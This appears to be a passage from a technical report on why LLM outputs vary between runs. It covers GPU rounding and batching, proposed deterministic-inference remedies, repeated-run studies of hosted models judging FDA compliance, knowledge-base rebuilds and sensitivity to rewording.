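On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the reasoning model's texts diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet the standard deviation of its score in BF16 was only about 1 point. The overall score can therefore stay steady while the text varies a great deal, although some individual answers may change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

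Output varied slightly more on NVIDIA's A100 GPU than on its L40S, and more with four GPUs than with two. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches when they held each batch size constant and changed the number of GPUs. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches when they used one GPU and changed the other requests in the batch. Because the two groups measured different things, their results don't necessarily conflict, but an operator can't rely on either one to pick a "safe" batch size.

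Running everything in FP32 would be the simplest fix, but it would be slow. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems. It is little faster than full FP32, because GPUs have special circuits for 16-bit multiplication that FP32 calculations don't use. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) found that LayerCast in FP32 took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token as BF16.

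### Other remedies and their limits

LLM-42, a system from Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, lets the server run at full speed and checks the result afterwards. The ordinary kernels produce a run of tokens, say 64. A second pass recomputes the same tokens in a batch of fixed size, so its rounding never changes. The server releases the tokens if the two passes agree. If they differ at token 20, it keeps the first 19, takes token 20 from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there.

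LLM-42 adds overhead only to requests that need determinism. In one test with 11 requests, the standard software produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the batch-invariant mode slowed all of them and total output fell to 415 tokens a second, compared with 911 for LLM-42.

CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided the batch size doesn't change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, which was 256 in tests. This works well on a busy server, where most of the 256 places hold real requests. With only one request, nearly all the work goes into padding, and CoRun becomes slower than batch-invariant kernels.

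CoRun's designers give a proof that its output repeats, but they tested the running system on only 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight tokens per answer. Answers that short may end before any difference in wording appears, since He's completions did not diverge until token 103. However, the test also required the probability of each chosen token to match exactly, which would expose rounding differences too small to change a word.

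*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deterministic if any two runs with the same model, configuration, prompt and starting state for the random-number generator give bit-for-bit identical scores, and the same token, at every position that both runs reach. This must hold whatever the server does differently between the runs, including how it batches requests, splits prompts or reuses saved work.

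Some existing deterministic modes do not meet this standard. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running LLMs, each with two versions of the attention software. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. The fourth, in SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 cases when they compared the scores computed while writing a text with those computed while reading the same text back. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four combinations produced mismatches in every kind of test, including the one that changed only the batch. Most mismatches in the scores would not change a word, but an organisation that has promised identical output has to test its own model rather than rely on a "deterministic" setting.

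Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It has a machine-checked proof in two parts, one for the program that schedules requests and manages saved work and one for the kernels. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Many of the largest models use this design.

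HEAL, by Zhu and colleagues, aims instead to get the same answers from different makes of GPU. They examined the kernels' instructions and found that most of the arithmetic already takes place in 32 bits. Digits are lost when one kernel rounds its result to 16 bits to pass it to the next. HEAL preserves these digits by storing some values in a more efficient 16-bit format and splitting others into a main part and a remainder, which the GPU's fast circuits can multiply separately. The scores still differ slightly from one GPU to another, but seldom by enough to change an answer.

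| Remedy | What it holds fixed | Measured cost | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | The order of additions at every batch size | 62% more time in Thinking Machines Lab's improved version; 24–36% lower throughput in offline tests by Gond and colleagues | On a different type of GPU, and with some models |
| LLM-42 | The size of the checking pass | About 2% lower output when one request in 11 needs it | When most requests need it; it also can't share saved prompt work between requests |
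| CoRun | The batch size | Usually slower than standard software, but 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels | On quiet servers, and after a change of GPU type, number of GPUs or kernel version |
| Vosti | The kernels and their settings | Slower than standard software, but generates text 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode | With several GPUs, mixture-of-experts models or any change of configuration |
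| HEAL | The size of the rounding error | 70–120% more time per token than BF16 | Where the record must match bit for bit |

These costs were measured on different models, machines and workloads, in most cases by the people who built the remedy. The only direct disagreement is about LLM-42. Gond and colleagues report that it beats SGLang's deterministic mode in nearly every offline test, even when all requests need repeatable answers. Zhao and colleagues, who built a rival system, found that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when all requests need repeatable answers, and that it discarded 45% of the tokens it generated with a mixture-of-experts model. Gond and colleagues had to recompute at most 11% in their offline tests with Llama. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which then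 performs a different calculation. Both results could well be right for the models tested.

The last column matters most to an auditor. Only HEAL is designed to keep working after a change of GPU, and it doesn't guarantee identical output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels still depend on the type of GPU. A company that wants to reproduce a label exactly in ten years' time would have to keep the software and a working machine of the same type.

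### Randomness that has nothing to do with rounding

Some variation is deliberate. When the software samples tokens, two runs can differ even if their scores are identical. Users can make the random draws repeatable by supplying a seed, a number from which the software generates the same sequence each time. The server then has to tie that sequence to the request rather than to its place in the batch, which may change as other requests finish. CoRun does this, and SGLang has a sampling function for the same purpose. Even with a seed, the text can differ because rounding can change the probabilities to which the software applies the draws.

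Users may also be unable to change the temperature. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, their interface fixed it at 1. If an interface rejects a temperature of 0 with an error message, the user at least knows that the output is sampled. An interface that accepts the setting but ignores it is worse for an audited record, because the log will show a temperature of 0 that the provider never applied. Better kernels can't help in either case. An organisation should therefore check what a setting does before writing it into a validation plan.

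### Different text and different verdicts

None of this shows how often a recorded verdict changes. The 80 texts about Feynman could all have supported the same label, and two reports could differ only in the word that determines the verdict. That frequency depends on how many records are close calls, how much the model writes before it gives the label, and how much server load varies.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring how often rerunning a request changes the answer. On 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, between 8% and 17% of BF16 answers differed from those of an FP32 reference, depending on the model, compared with 0.1% or less for HEAL. But they compared low precision with high precision, while an auditor who reruns a request will usually be comparing two low-precision runs. Those two runs could agree with each other more or less often than either agrees with the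 reference. Measuring this requires sending the same requests repeatedly and counting the labels that change.

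## Repeated-run experiments on the same request

Researchers have sent the same requests repeatedly to commercial services and to models on their own machines, and have rebuilt entire knowledge bases several times. Hosted models often give the same label with different evidence, and for a minority of requests they change the label too. The size of that minority depends partly on how many times researchers repeat each request.

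### Counting disagreements

Suppose a model gives its usual label for pump 7 in 90% of runs and a different one in the other 10%. Two runs agree if both give the usual label (81%) or both give the other one (1%), so they differ 18% of the time. For labels with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

P(two runs differ) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Researchers estimate how often runs of the same request give different answers by comparing every pair of runs. Five runs make ten pairs, so if four runs give the same answer and one gives another, four of the ten pairs differ.

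Many studies report a simpler figure, the number of requests on which anything changed. This figure grows with the number of runs. In an experiment by Suzuki, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed its label on 14 of 70 prompts in five runs and on 22 in ten runs. The probability that two runs differed was about the same on both days of the test, at 10% and 12%.

A few repeated runs with no change in the label are weak evidence that the label is stable. If a request has a probability r of producing an unusual label on each run, the probability of five usual labels in a row is (1 − r)⁵, which stays above 5% until r reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. At the customary 95% confidence level, five identical runs therefore rule out only values of r above 45%. It takes 29 identical runs to rule out an r of 10%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

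Testing many requests gives a tighter limit on a different quantity, the share of requests whose label changes across repeated runs. If none of 70 requests changes its label in five runs, that share is probably below 4.2% among similar requests. A hospital could quote that figure for its records as a whole, but would still not know whether the verdict on pump 7 was stable.

Small samples make rankings of models unreliable too. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) had eight open models list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, with two to five runs per prompt. Sarkar then repeatedly redrew the set of prompts at random and ranked the models again. The least repeatable model stayed last in 99% of the redraws, but the top model stayed first in only 68%, so the ranking was reliable enough to rule out the worst model but not to choose the best.

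### Fourteen commercial deployments

Suzuki's October 2026 experiment is the closest of these studies to audited work. He took requirements from FDA guidance on blood glucose meters and asked models whether manufacturers' public documents met them. Each answer had to contain a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a short reason and quoted passages. He wrote 70 prompts of 12,000 to 500,000 characters and sent each one five times on each of two consecutive days. The requests went to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each reached through both the provider's own interface and a cloud platform, for a total of 14 deployments.

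One requirement called for at least two meters "in this study" and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In five runs on the same day, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave all three possible labels. One run answered Satisfied, citing precision studies that used ten meters. Another answered Not satisfied, citing studies in which five meters made two measurements each. The other three answered Cannot determine. The cited passages came from the same document, and the runs may have interpreted "this study" differently.

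The table gives the first day's results. In each cell, the first number is for the provider's own interface and the second for the cloud platform.

| Model | Prompts with a changed label (of 70) | Prompts with changed passages | Prompts with any change in the text | Chance that two runs differ in label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 | 0% / 0.9% |
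| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 | 3.4% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 | 8.1% / 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 | 9.1% / 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 | 4.6% / 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 | 10.3% / 13.7% |

Ten of the fourteen deployments changed at least one label that day. Two more, both Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed labels only between the two days, bringing the total to twelve. If 1,000 records resembled these prompts, rerunning them once with Claude Opus 5.5 would change about 80 labels.

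Most of these changes were between giving a verdict and declining to give one. Suzuki's supplementary counts for the first day add up to 101 cases in which a deployment changed its label for a prompt, and Cannot determine was one of the labels in 81 of them. The other 20 include reversals between Satisfied and Not satisfied, and may also include a few cases where an OpenAI model failed to return a usable answer, which Suzuki counted as changes. An organisation that sends every Cannot determine result to a person would therefore catch some of the instability, but only when the run it recorded gave that label.

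The cited evidence changed more often than the label in 12 of the 14 deployments, and never less often. Claude Haiku 5.5, reached through Anthropic's own interface, kept its label on 57 prompts but cited different passages on 30 of those. The comparison was lenient, since two quotations counted as the same passage if they overlapped by a single character. A document may state the number of meters in several places, so citing different evidence isn't necessarily a fault. But an auditor who reruns the request to check why a requirement was marked Satisfied may find the same label supported by a different study.

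Suzuki requested temperature 0 throughout, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at that setting. The other Anthropic models and both OpenAI models rejected it, and Google's models accept but ignore it. For most of the table, the variation therefore includes deliberate sampling as well as rounding differences. The results describe what customers get from these services, which is what matters to a prospective buyer, but they can't show how stable the same models would be under greedy decoding.

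Suzuki did not measure accuracy, so a stable deployment in the table may be consistently wrong. He also benefits from finding variation in rival services, because his company sells a deterministic system and he is the inventor on a provisional patent application that covers it. However, he reported that some of Google's and Anthropic's deployments kept almost every label. All the calls to commercial services cost about $1,300, so another team could repeat this part of the work cheaply.

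### Routes, days and reasoning

In Suzuki's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5's text varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's interface and on 2 through Amazon Bedrock, under the same version name and request settings. The gap in labels, 4 against 0, could easily be chance, but the gaps in passages and text are too large for that. He found no clear difference between routes for the other six models on the first day. Most of those models' text varied on every prompt through both routes, which would hide any difference in how often it changed.

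Testing on a single day can also miss changes between days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt on each day, but from one day to the next, one label changed through one route and two through the other. Through the cloud platform, the probability that two of its outputs differed was at most 7% within a day and 52% between days. Claude Haiku 4.5 on Bedrock, among the steadiest deployments in the table, also became less consistent overnight in a follow-up with shorter prompts. On 14 October, it returned identical text in every run of each prompt, but on 15 October about a quarter of the pairs of runs differed and some labels changed.

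Suzuki tested the eight deployments that let users reduce the model's reasoning, and label changes became more common in seven of them at the lowest setting. With GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's interface, the number of prompts with label changes rose from 14 to 42, although a small part of that increase came from calls that reached the length limit without producing a usable answer. These results run against the expectation that a model that writes less before it answers should vary less, because it reaches fewer near-ties between words.

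Yuan and colleagues found greater variation in reasoning models, but this doesn't contradict Suzuki's result. They compared different models under greedy decoding, whereas Suzuki compared each model with itself, mostly with sampling on. One plausible explanation is that a model's reasoning varies between runs but usually reaches the same verdict. A model that has to answer at once may give two labels similar probability, and sampling then picks between them.

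In the follow-up, Suzuki replaced whole documents with six relevant passages, about 8,000 characters in all. For Claude Opus 5.5 and both GPT-6 models, through every route, the probability that two runs gave different labels fell by between 20% and 75%. The uncertainty is wide, and the generated text still changed on nearly every prompt. But an organisation that cares mainly about the label might gain more from selecting the evidence first than from adjusting the model's settings.

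### How many labels change through rounding alone

Suzuki ran open models on his own server with greedy decoding to separate the effects of rounding from those of sampling. He sent each of the 70 prompts to Google's Gemma 4 31B five times, with eight senders running at once, first with batch-invariant kernels and then without. With the kernels on, each prompt's five outputs were identical, and all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier test that sent one request at a time. With the kernels off, the text changed on 58 prompts and the label on 5.

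Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave a similar result on the 57 prompts short enough for it. Nothing changed with the batch-invariant kernels on, but 50 texts and 4 labels changed with them off. A newer Qwen model, which could not run in batch-invariant mode, changed 12 of 70 labels. For the two models that Suzuki could test both ways, rounding and batching alone altered about 7% of labels over five runs. Labels changed much less often than texts, but that rate would still affect dozens of verdicts in a file of a thousand. Batch invariance removed the changes but took 18% more time.

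### Hosted models and models run locally

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight common tasks, using settings that were supposed to make the output deterministic. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. They also introduced separate measures for agreement in the raw text and agreement in the extracted answer, a distinction that many later papers have kept.

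In *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026), Rover, Siqueira and colleagues ran 4,104 experiments across eight models and five providers. They asked the models to summarize well-known AI papers and give five facts about each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed where the provider accepted one. Hosted models produced exactly the same output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run on a local machine.

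This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Suzuki points out, the 22% is an average over the two hosted models that did every task. The rates on Rover and colleagues' project page show that these are GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which average 22.1% across the two basic tasks. Outputs from DeepSeek's hosted model matched each other 80% of the time on extraction and 76% on summaries. Including that model and Perplexity's Sonar would raise the average to 32%, even though Sonar searches the web before answering, so its input may differ between runs.

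The local models were also far smaller, with seven to nine billion weights, so differences between the models could explain the gap as much as the hosting. When Rover and colleagues ran one of them, Llama 3 8B, through a cloud provider, its outputs were nearly as consistent as those of the local models. They conclude that the complexity of large commercial services causes the variation, rather than cloud hosting itself. Suzuki's test supports that conclusion more directly, because he changed only one setting on one server.

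In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie avoided the problem of comparing different models. They had open models classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each. Through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosting companies, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time, depending on the set-up. On the researchers' own hardware, all of them did. A hundred identical labels rule out a change rate above about 3%, so 100 runs give much stronger evidence of stability than five could.

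Rover and colleagues at first described the variation in their hosted outputs as hidden because they took the outputs to be equivalent in meaning, with a standard similarity score above 0.97 out of 1. They later examined ten disagreements about studies of air pollution and breathing problems. A second LLM, which didn't know where the outputs came from, classed five pairs as real contradictions, three as equivalent and two as ambiguous. Ten cases judged by another model are weak evidence of how often contradictions occur, but they are enough to show that a high similarity score can't certify a record, since two nearly identical sentences can differ in the one number or word that decides the verdict.

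### Rebuilding a knowledge base ten times

An organisation could try to avoid this variation by using an LLM once, to fill a knowledge base, and then having a conventional program draw the conclusions. The program would be repeatable, but the LLM might have filled the knowledge base differently on another run. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested how much the contents differ between runs.

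Each run began with a request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini for every fact about one entity, such as the Babylonian king Hammurabi, in the form subject, relation, object. Each new named entity among the objects became the subject of another request, until no new ones appeared. There were ten runs at temperature 0 for each of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German shares.

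The finished knowledge bases were similar in size but much less similar in content. Those on Babylon averaged 1,670 entities, with a standard deviation of about 12%. Giordano and Razniewski measured overlap as the number of entities two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. Average overlap was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the share index.

An overlap of 0.33 means that two runs of equal size share half of their entities, not a third. If run A and run B each contain 100 entities and share 50, then 150 different entities appear in total and the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Roughly half of the entities in one Babylon run therefore also appeared in another, and for the share index about two-thirds did.

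Giordano and Razniewski's figures suggest that differences in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", explain little of the variation between runs, although the paper describes the extracted knowledge as consistent but "variably expressed". When the researchers also counted near-identical names as matches, 58% of Babylon entities had a counterpart in another run, compared with half when only exact matches counted. Of 1,060 entities that appeared in the first run but not the second, only 152 had a close match in the second.

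Many of the rest went missing because leaving out one fact can keep the model from reaching the entity that the fact mentions, or anything connected only through that entity. The number of facts about Hammurabi himself ranged from 14 to 40. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, had seven facts in two of the runs and none in the other eight. Well-known entities were more stable than obscure ones, which is a drawback for a company whose pump lots and supplier codes are obscure.

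Giordano and Razniewski then varied the conditions for the Babylon topic.

| What changed | Average overlap in entities | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | All ten runs finished |
| The starting entity | 0.33 | Similar size |
| Temperature 1 instead of 0 | 0.32 | Similar size |
| The model | 0.27 | Three of the six models never finished |
| The language of the prompt | 0.01, or 0.06 after translation into English | Three of the ten languages never finished; sizes ranged from 412 to 11,759 entities |

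Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made almost no difference, so requesting greedy decoding hardly improved repeatability in this project. Language had the largest effect, though machine translation added noise to that comparison. The Italian, German and French runs kept producing slight variants of existing entities until the researchers stopped them after 96 hours.

Giordano and Razniewski found that combining runs made the results more consistent. When they kept only the entities that appeared in each of three runs, the share with a close match in another three-run combination rose from 58% to 75%. But each combination retained only about 560 to 690 entities, well under half of a typical run. They did not check whether the facts were true, and an error that the model makes every time would remain after this filtering.

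The experiment drew on facts from a model's memory, whereas an organisation would normally extract them from its own documents. Extraction should be more stable, but its results can still vary between runs. Sarkar's prompts mostly contained rules that their writers had explicitly marked, so the models had little to do but copy them. The average overlap between runs still ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, depending on the model. On files without such marks, the overlap averaged 0.22.

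Other tasks with several steps have the same weakness. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), models carried out a data analysis ending in a regression, ten times for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. Even temperature 0 did not guarantee the same results. For a knowledge base, the practical answer is to build it once, have people review it and store it. Later changes should be individual edits, because a complete rebuild could replace much of what the reviewers approved.

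### Is the variation useful?

Several groups of social scientists have concluded that identical output is the wrong goal. In *Randomness in large language models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat LLM outputs as draws from a distribution, not as fixed measurements. They illustrate this by classifying corporate filings as positive or negative in tone.

The argument is convincing for that kind of work. If each of 1,000 filings independently had a 10% chance of receiving its less common label, about 180 labels would differ between two runs, but the share of positive filings would have a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) counts a replication as successful if its results fall within margins fixed beforehand, such as two standard deviations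 of the original average, even if many individual labels differ.

*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) warns that researchers who insist on exact repetition give up the best available models, as well as any large project that the slower repeatable methods would push over budget. It adds that economists have long relied on data collected by research assistants, though nobody expects a second assistant to produce exactly the same spreadsheet from the same archive.

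*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) states that treating outputs as random draws assumes that their distribution stays the same over time. Ten runs in one afternoon describe only that afternoon's outputs. Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels were stable within each day but changed between days, a change that such a short test can miss.

Suzuki accepts that statistical consistency is enough for questions about whole populations, and cites a 2026 framework by Shyr and colleagues for measuring the repeatability and reproducibility of LLMs. But he argues that a recorded judgement is an individual decision, so it does not help the manufacturer of one glucose meter to know that errors cancel out across a thousand others.

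He is right that averages don't help here, but that doesn't mean the single record should come from a single deterministic answer. In *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism hides a model's uncertainty. For example, five runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the requirement about "this study" produced three different labels. A deterministic version of the model would have produced the same one of those labels every time, and the expert checking it would have had no sign that the case was doubtful. For an individual decision, knowing that may be more useful than getting an exact match on a rerun.

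Taking a majority vote over several runs is the usual compromise, but it works best when single runs already agree most of the time. If a model gives its usual label 90% of the time and one other label otherwise, two single runs differ 18% of the time, while two votes of five runs each differ 1.7% of the time. If the model gives its usual label 60% of the time, voting reduces disagreement only from 48% to 43%. When the vote is close, the vote counts are more informative than the winning label, so the record should include both.

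An organisation that runs its own model can make its answers repeatable and still measure their uncertainty. It could draw 20 answers with 20 recorded seeds on a server with batch-invariant kernels, then store the most common label and the count for each label. An auditor with the same configuration could regenerate all 20 answers. Suzuki instead suggests deliberately varying the configuration of a deterministic system to see which labels change. Both methods require the organisation to pay for extra runs. Customers of most hosted services can't use the first method because their provider doesn't guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer.

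More runs can also improve accuracy if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a hosted model had to write a program reproducing the rules of a small simulated world. The researchers sent one request 50 times with the same seed, and 18 of the programs were exactly right. Someone who can test each program against the world needs only a few attempts to find a good one. On a version of the game Minesweeper, none of the 50 programs was right at any level of difficulty, so repetition would not have helped. There is also no automatic test for whether a meter study satisfies the FDA's guidance, so an expert who receives 20 answers still has to read the documents to find out which is correct.

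## Rewording experiments and sensitivity to the prompt

A server with batch-invariant kernels returns the same text whenever it receives the same request. Its users may still be unable to predict the answer, because people rarely phrase a question the same way twice. For example, one inspector might ask, "Must pump 7 be quarantined?" and another might ask, "Does pump 7 have to go into quarantine?" A deterministic model could answer "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second every time.

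A simple formal knowledge base is sound and complete, so two logically equivalent queries must give the same result. For example, a search for pumps that come from lot 12 and need quarantine produces the same list whichever condition the user enters first.

The guarantee covers only the vocabulary that the rules use. Suppose the manufacturer's notice describes lot 12 as "withdrawn from the market". If a clerk enters withdrawn(lot12), the engine will not quarantine pump 7, because the hospital's rule mentions only recalled lots. Someone has to add a rule that a withdrawn lot counts as recalled, and that person might hesitate because European device law uses "recall" for getting back devices that have already reached users and "withdrawal" for stopping the supply of devices that have not. An LLM needs no extra rule and will often treat the two words as equivalent, but it may do so in one sentence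 and not in the next.

The two words also show the main difficulty in rewording experiments. A changed answer counts against a model only if both wordings mean the same thing, so each result depends on how well the researchers checked that they do.

### Kinds of rewording

| What changes | Example with pump 7 | Should the verdict stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The three statements appear as a list instead of a paragraph | Yes |
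| Wording of the instruction | "Answer Yes or No" becomes "Reply with one word, Yes or No" | Yes |
| Order of premises or options | The recall notice comes before the goods-received record | Yes |
| Paraphrase of the content | "Recalled" becomes "withdrawn from the market" | Only if both mean the same here |
| Language | The question and documents are in German | Yes, if the translation is exact |
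| Irrelevant addition | A sentence gives the colour of the pump | Yes |

In the best-known result, from a 2023 experiment by Sclar and colleagues, trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and GSM-Symbolic, a test in which logically irrelevant clauses caused large swings in mathematics scores. The knowledge bases that Giordano and Razniewski rebuilt in ten languages suggest that language can matter even more than formatting. Most recent experiments, however, change the instruction or paraphrase the content.

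### Measuring paraphrase consistency

Average accuracy reveals little about sensitivity to wording. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, therefore measured paraphrase consistency, the probability that a model answers two wordings of one question either both correctly or both wrongly. If θ is the share of an item's wordings that the model answers correctly, then:

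paraphrase consistency = the average over all items of θ² + (1 − θ)²

Suppose a model is right 85% of the time. If it answers 85% of the items correctly in every wording and the other 15% wrongly in every wording, its consistency is 1. If it has an 85% chance of being right on each wording of every item, its consistency is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, the lowest possible value at that accuracy. Another model might get 70% of the items right in every wording and the other 30% right in half of their wordings. Its accuracy would also be 85%, and its consistency would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

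A reviewer auditing the fully consistent system could find the items it gets wrong and correct them once, but the least consistent system could get any item wrong the next time someone rephrased it.

Paraphrase consistency can miss changes in the verdict when there are more than two labels. If the right label is Satisfied, one wording might yield Not satisfied and another Cannot determine. Both answers are wrong, so they count as consistent, even though the recorded verdict would change.

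### Experiments on natural-language inference

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six language models trained specifically for natural-language inference, all far smaller than current LLMs. For each item a model labelled correctly, they generated five rewordings of the statement, such as "The sweat had built up on his face" for "Sweat built up upon his face". They kept a rewording only if the tested model labelled it and the original as entailing each other. Two people also compared 100 pairs and judged 99% equivalent.

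At least one of the five rewordings changed the label for 12.9% of items from the kind of text the models had trained on, and for 23.7% of items from other datasets. A stricter measure, which ignores changes from a definite verdict to neutral, gave 6.6% and 15.8%. Because each item had five rewordings, the average rewording changed between 2.6% and 12.9% of labels on text like the training data. A model could therefore label two sentences as equivalent and still give them different labels when each is compared with the same text.

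Srikanth and colleagues paid people to write the paraphrases and collected 7,782 valid ones for 1,000 problems. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase, and three other people checked a sample, with high agreement. A paraphrase didn't have to be strictly equivalent to the original. It could add a detail if the reasoning and the right answer stayed the same, so "The man saved 10% with a coupon" was acceptable for "The man got a discount".

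RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, had a consistency between 0.86 and 0.92 on the four sets of problems. On one set, its accuracy was 84.6% and its consistency was 0.901. The variance due to wording was therefore (1 − 0.901) / 2, or about 0.05, which is about 38% of the total variance in whether its answers were right (0.846 × 0.154, or about 0.13). A much cruder program, which used only short sequences of words, had perfect consistency on another set but was right 52% of the time, about as often as someone guessing.

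On three of the four sets, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones, which varied more in vocabulary and sentence structure. Most later experiments use machine-written paraphrases, so they probably underestimate how much a model's answers change when users rephrase a question.

### Newer models

Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings, with deterministic decoding. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and checked that each asked for the same information as the original. A second model checked that each paraphrase and its original entailed each other. People then judged about 1,250 pairs and found 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset.

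Rewording typically moved average accuracy by less than five points, but it changed many individual answers. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of school mathematics problems in their original wording and 93.6% by majority vote across wordings, but on 15% of the problems it was right in some wordings and wrong in others. On one set of factual questions, 21% had mixed results, some because the model declined to answer. The highest share of mixed results for any model was nearly 48%, for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

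Faulty paraphrases may explain part of this. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning, about 18% of sets of five would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. All 13 models, strong and weak, lost between 3 and 6.5 points on the school mathematics problems when Faghih and colleagues averaged over wordings. A few faulty paraphrases would produce that pattern, although the models may also have memorised the original wordings. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks on the paraphrases did not change their conclusions.

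Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, but neither group was fully consistent. *RoParQ* (2025) also found that consistency generally rises with size, and its method of training on paraphrased questions made small models about as consistent as much larger ones. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) changed the logical operators in reasoning problems without changing the right answer. The edits had no systematic effect on average accuracy, but some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, especially in the smallest models.

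If an experiment tries each wording only once, ordinary variation between runs can look like an effect of wording. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared the two by sending exact repeats and slightly reworded prompts to two small models, 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the share of outputs that were distinct texts rose from 24% with exact repeats to 57% with reworded prompts for GPT-4o mini, and from 9% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text even without rewording. Nicholson compared only the wording of the outputs, not their verdicts.

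In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) made a similar comparison for verdicts. They asked 25 models to assess 880 items, for example by deciding whether a statement was true or by rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Each model received each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with another. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". The table shows how often a model's answer changed.

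| Model | Yes/No, same instruction | Yes/No, reworded | Rating, same instruction | Rating, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8% | 2.4% | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 8.4% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 9.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 11.6% | 0% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.2% | 11.2% | 33.0% | 38.4% |

Llama 3 8B gave identical ratings each time it received the same instruction, but changed a third of them when the instruction was reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash varied so much between identical requests that rewording added little further variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded a model's result on a task from their averages if its repeats agreed less than 90% of the time. Among the remaining results, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points for Yes/No verdicts and 18.1 for ratings. Ratings remained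 the least stable task even when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two values, so the larger scale's extra room for small changes does not fully explain the instability.

This experiment's weakness is that no independent person or model assessed whether paired instructions called for the same judgement. Software confirmed only that they asked for the same labels and did not reverse the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues already knew that such checks matter, because they had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark in which, among other faults, one template reversed the meaning of the answers and so exaggerated every model's inconsistency.

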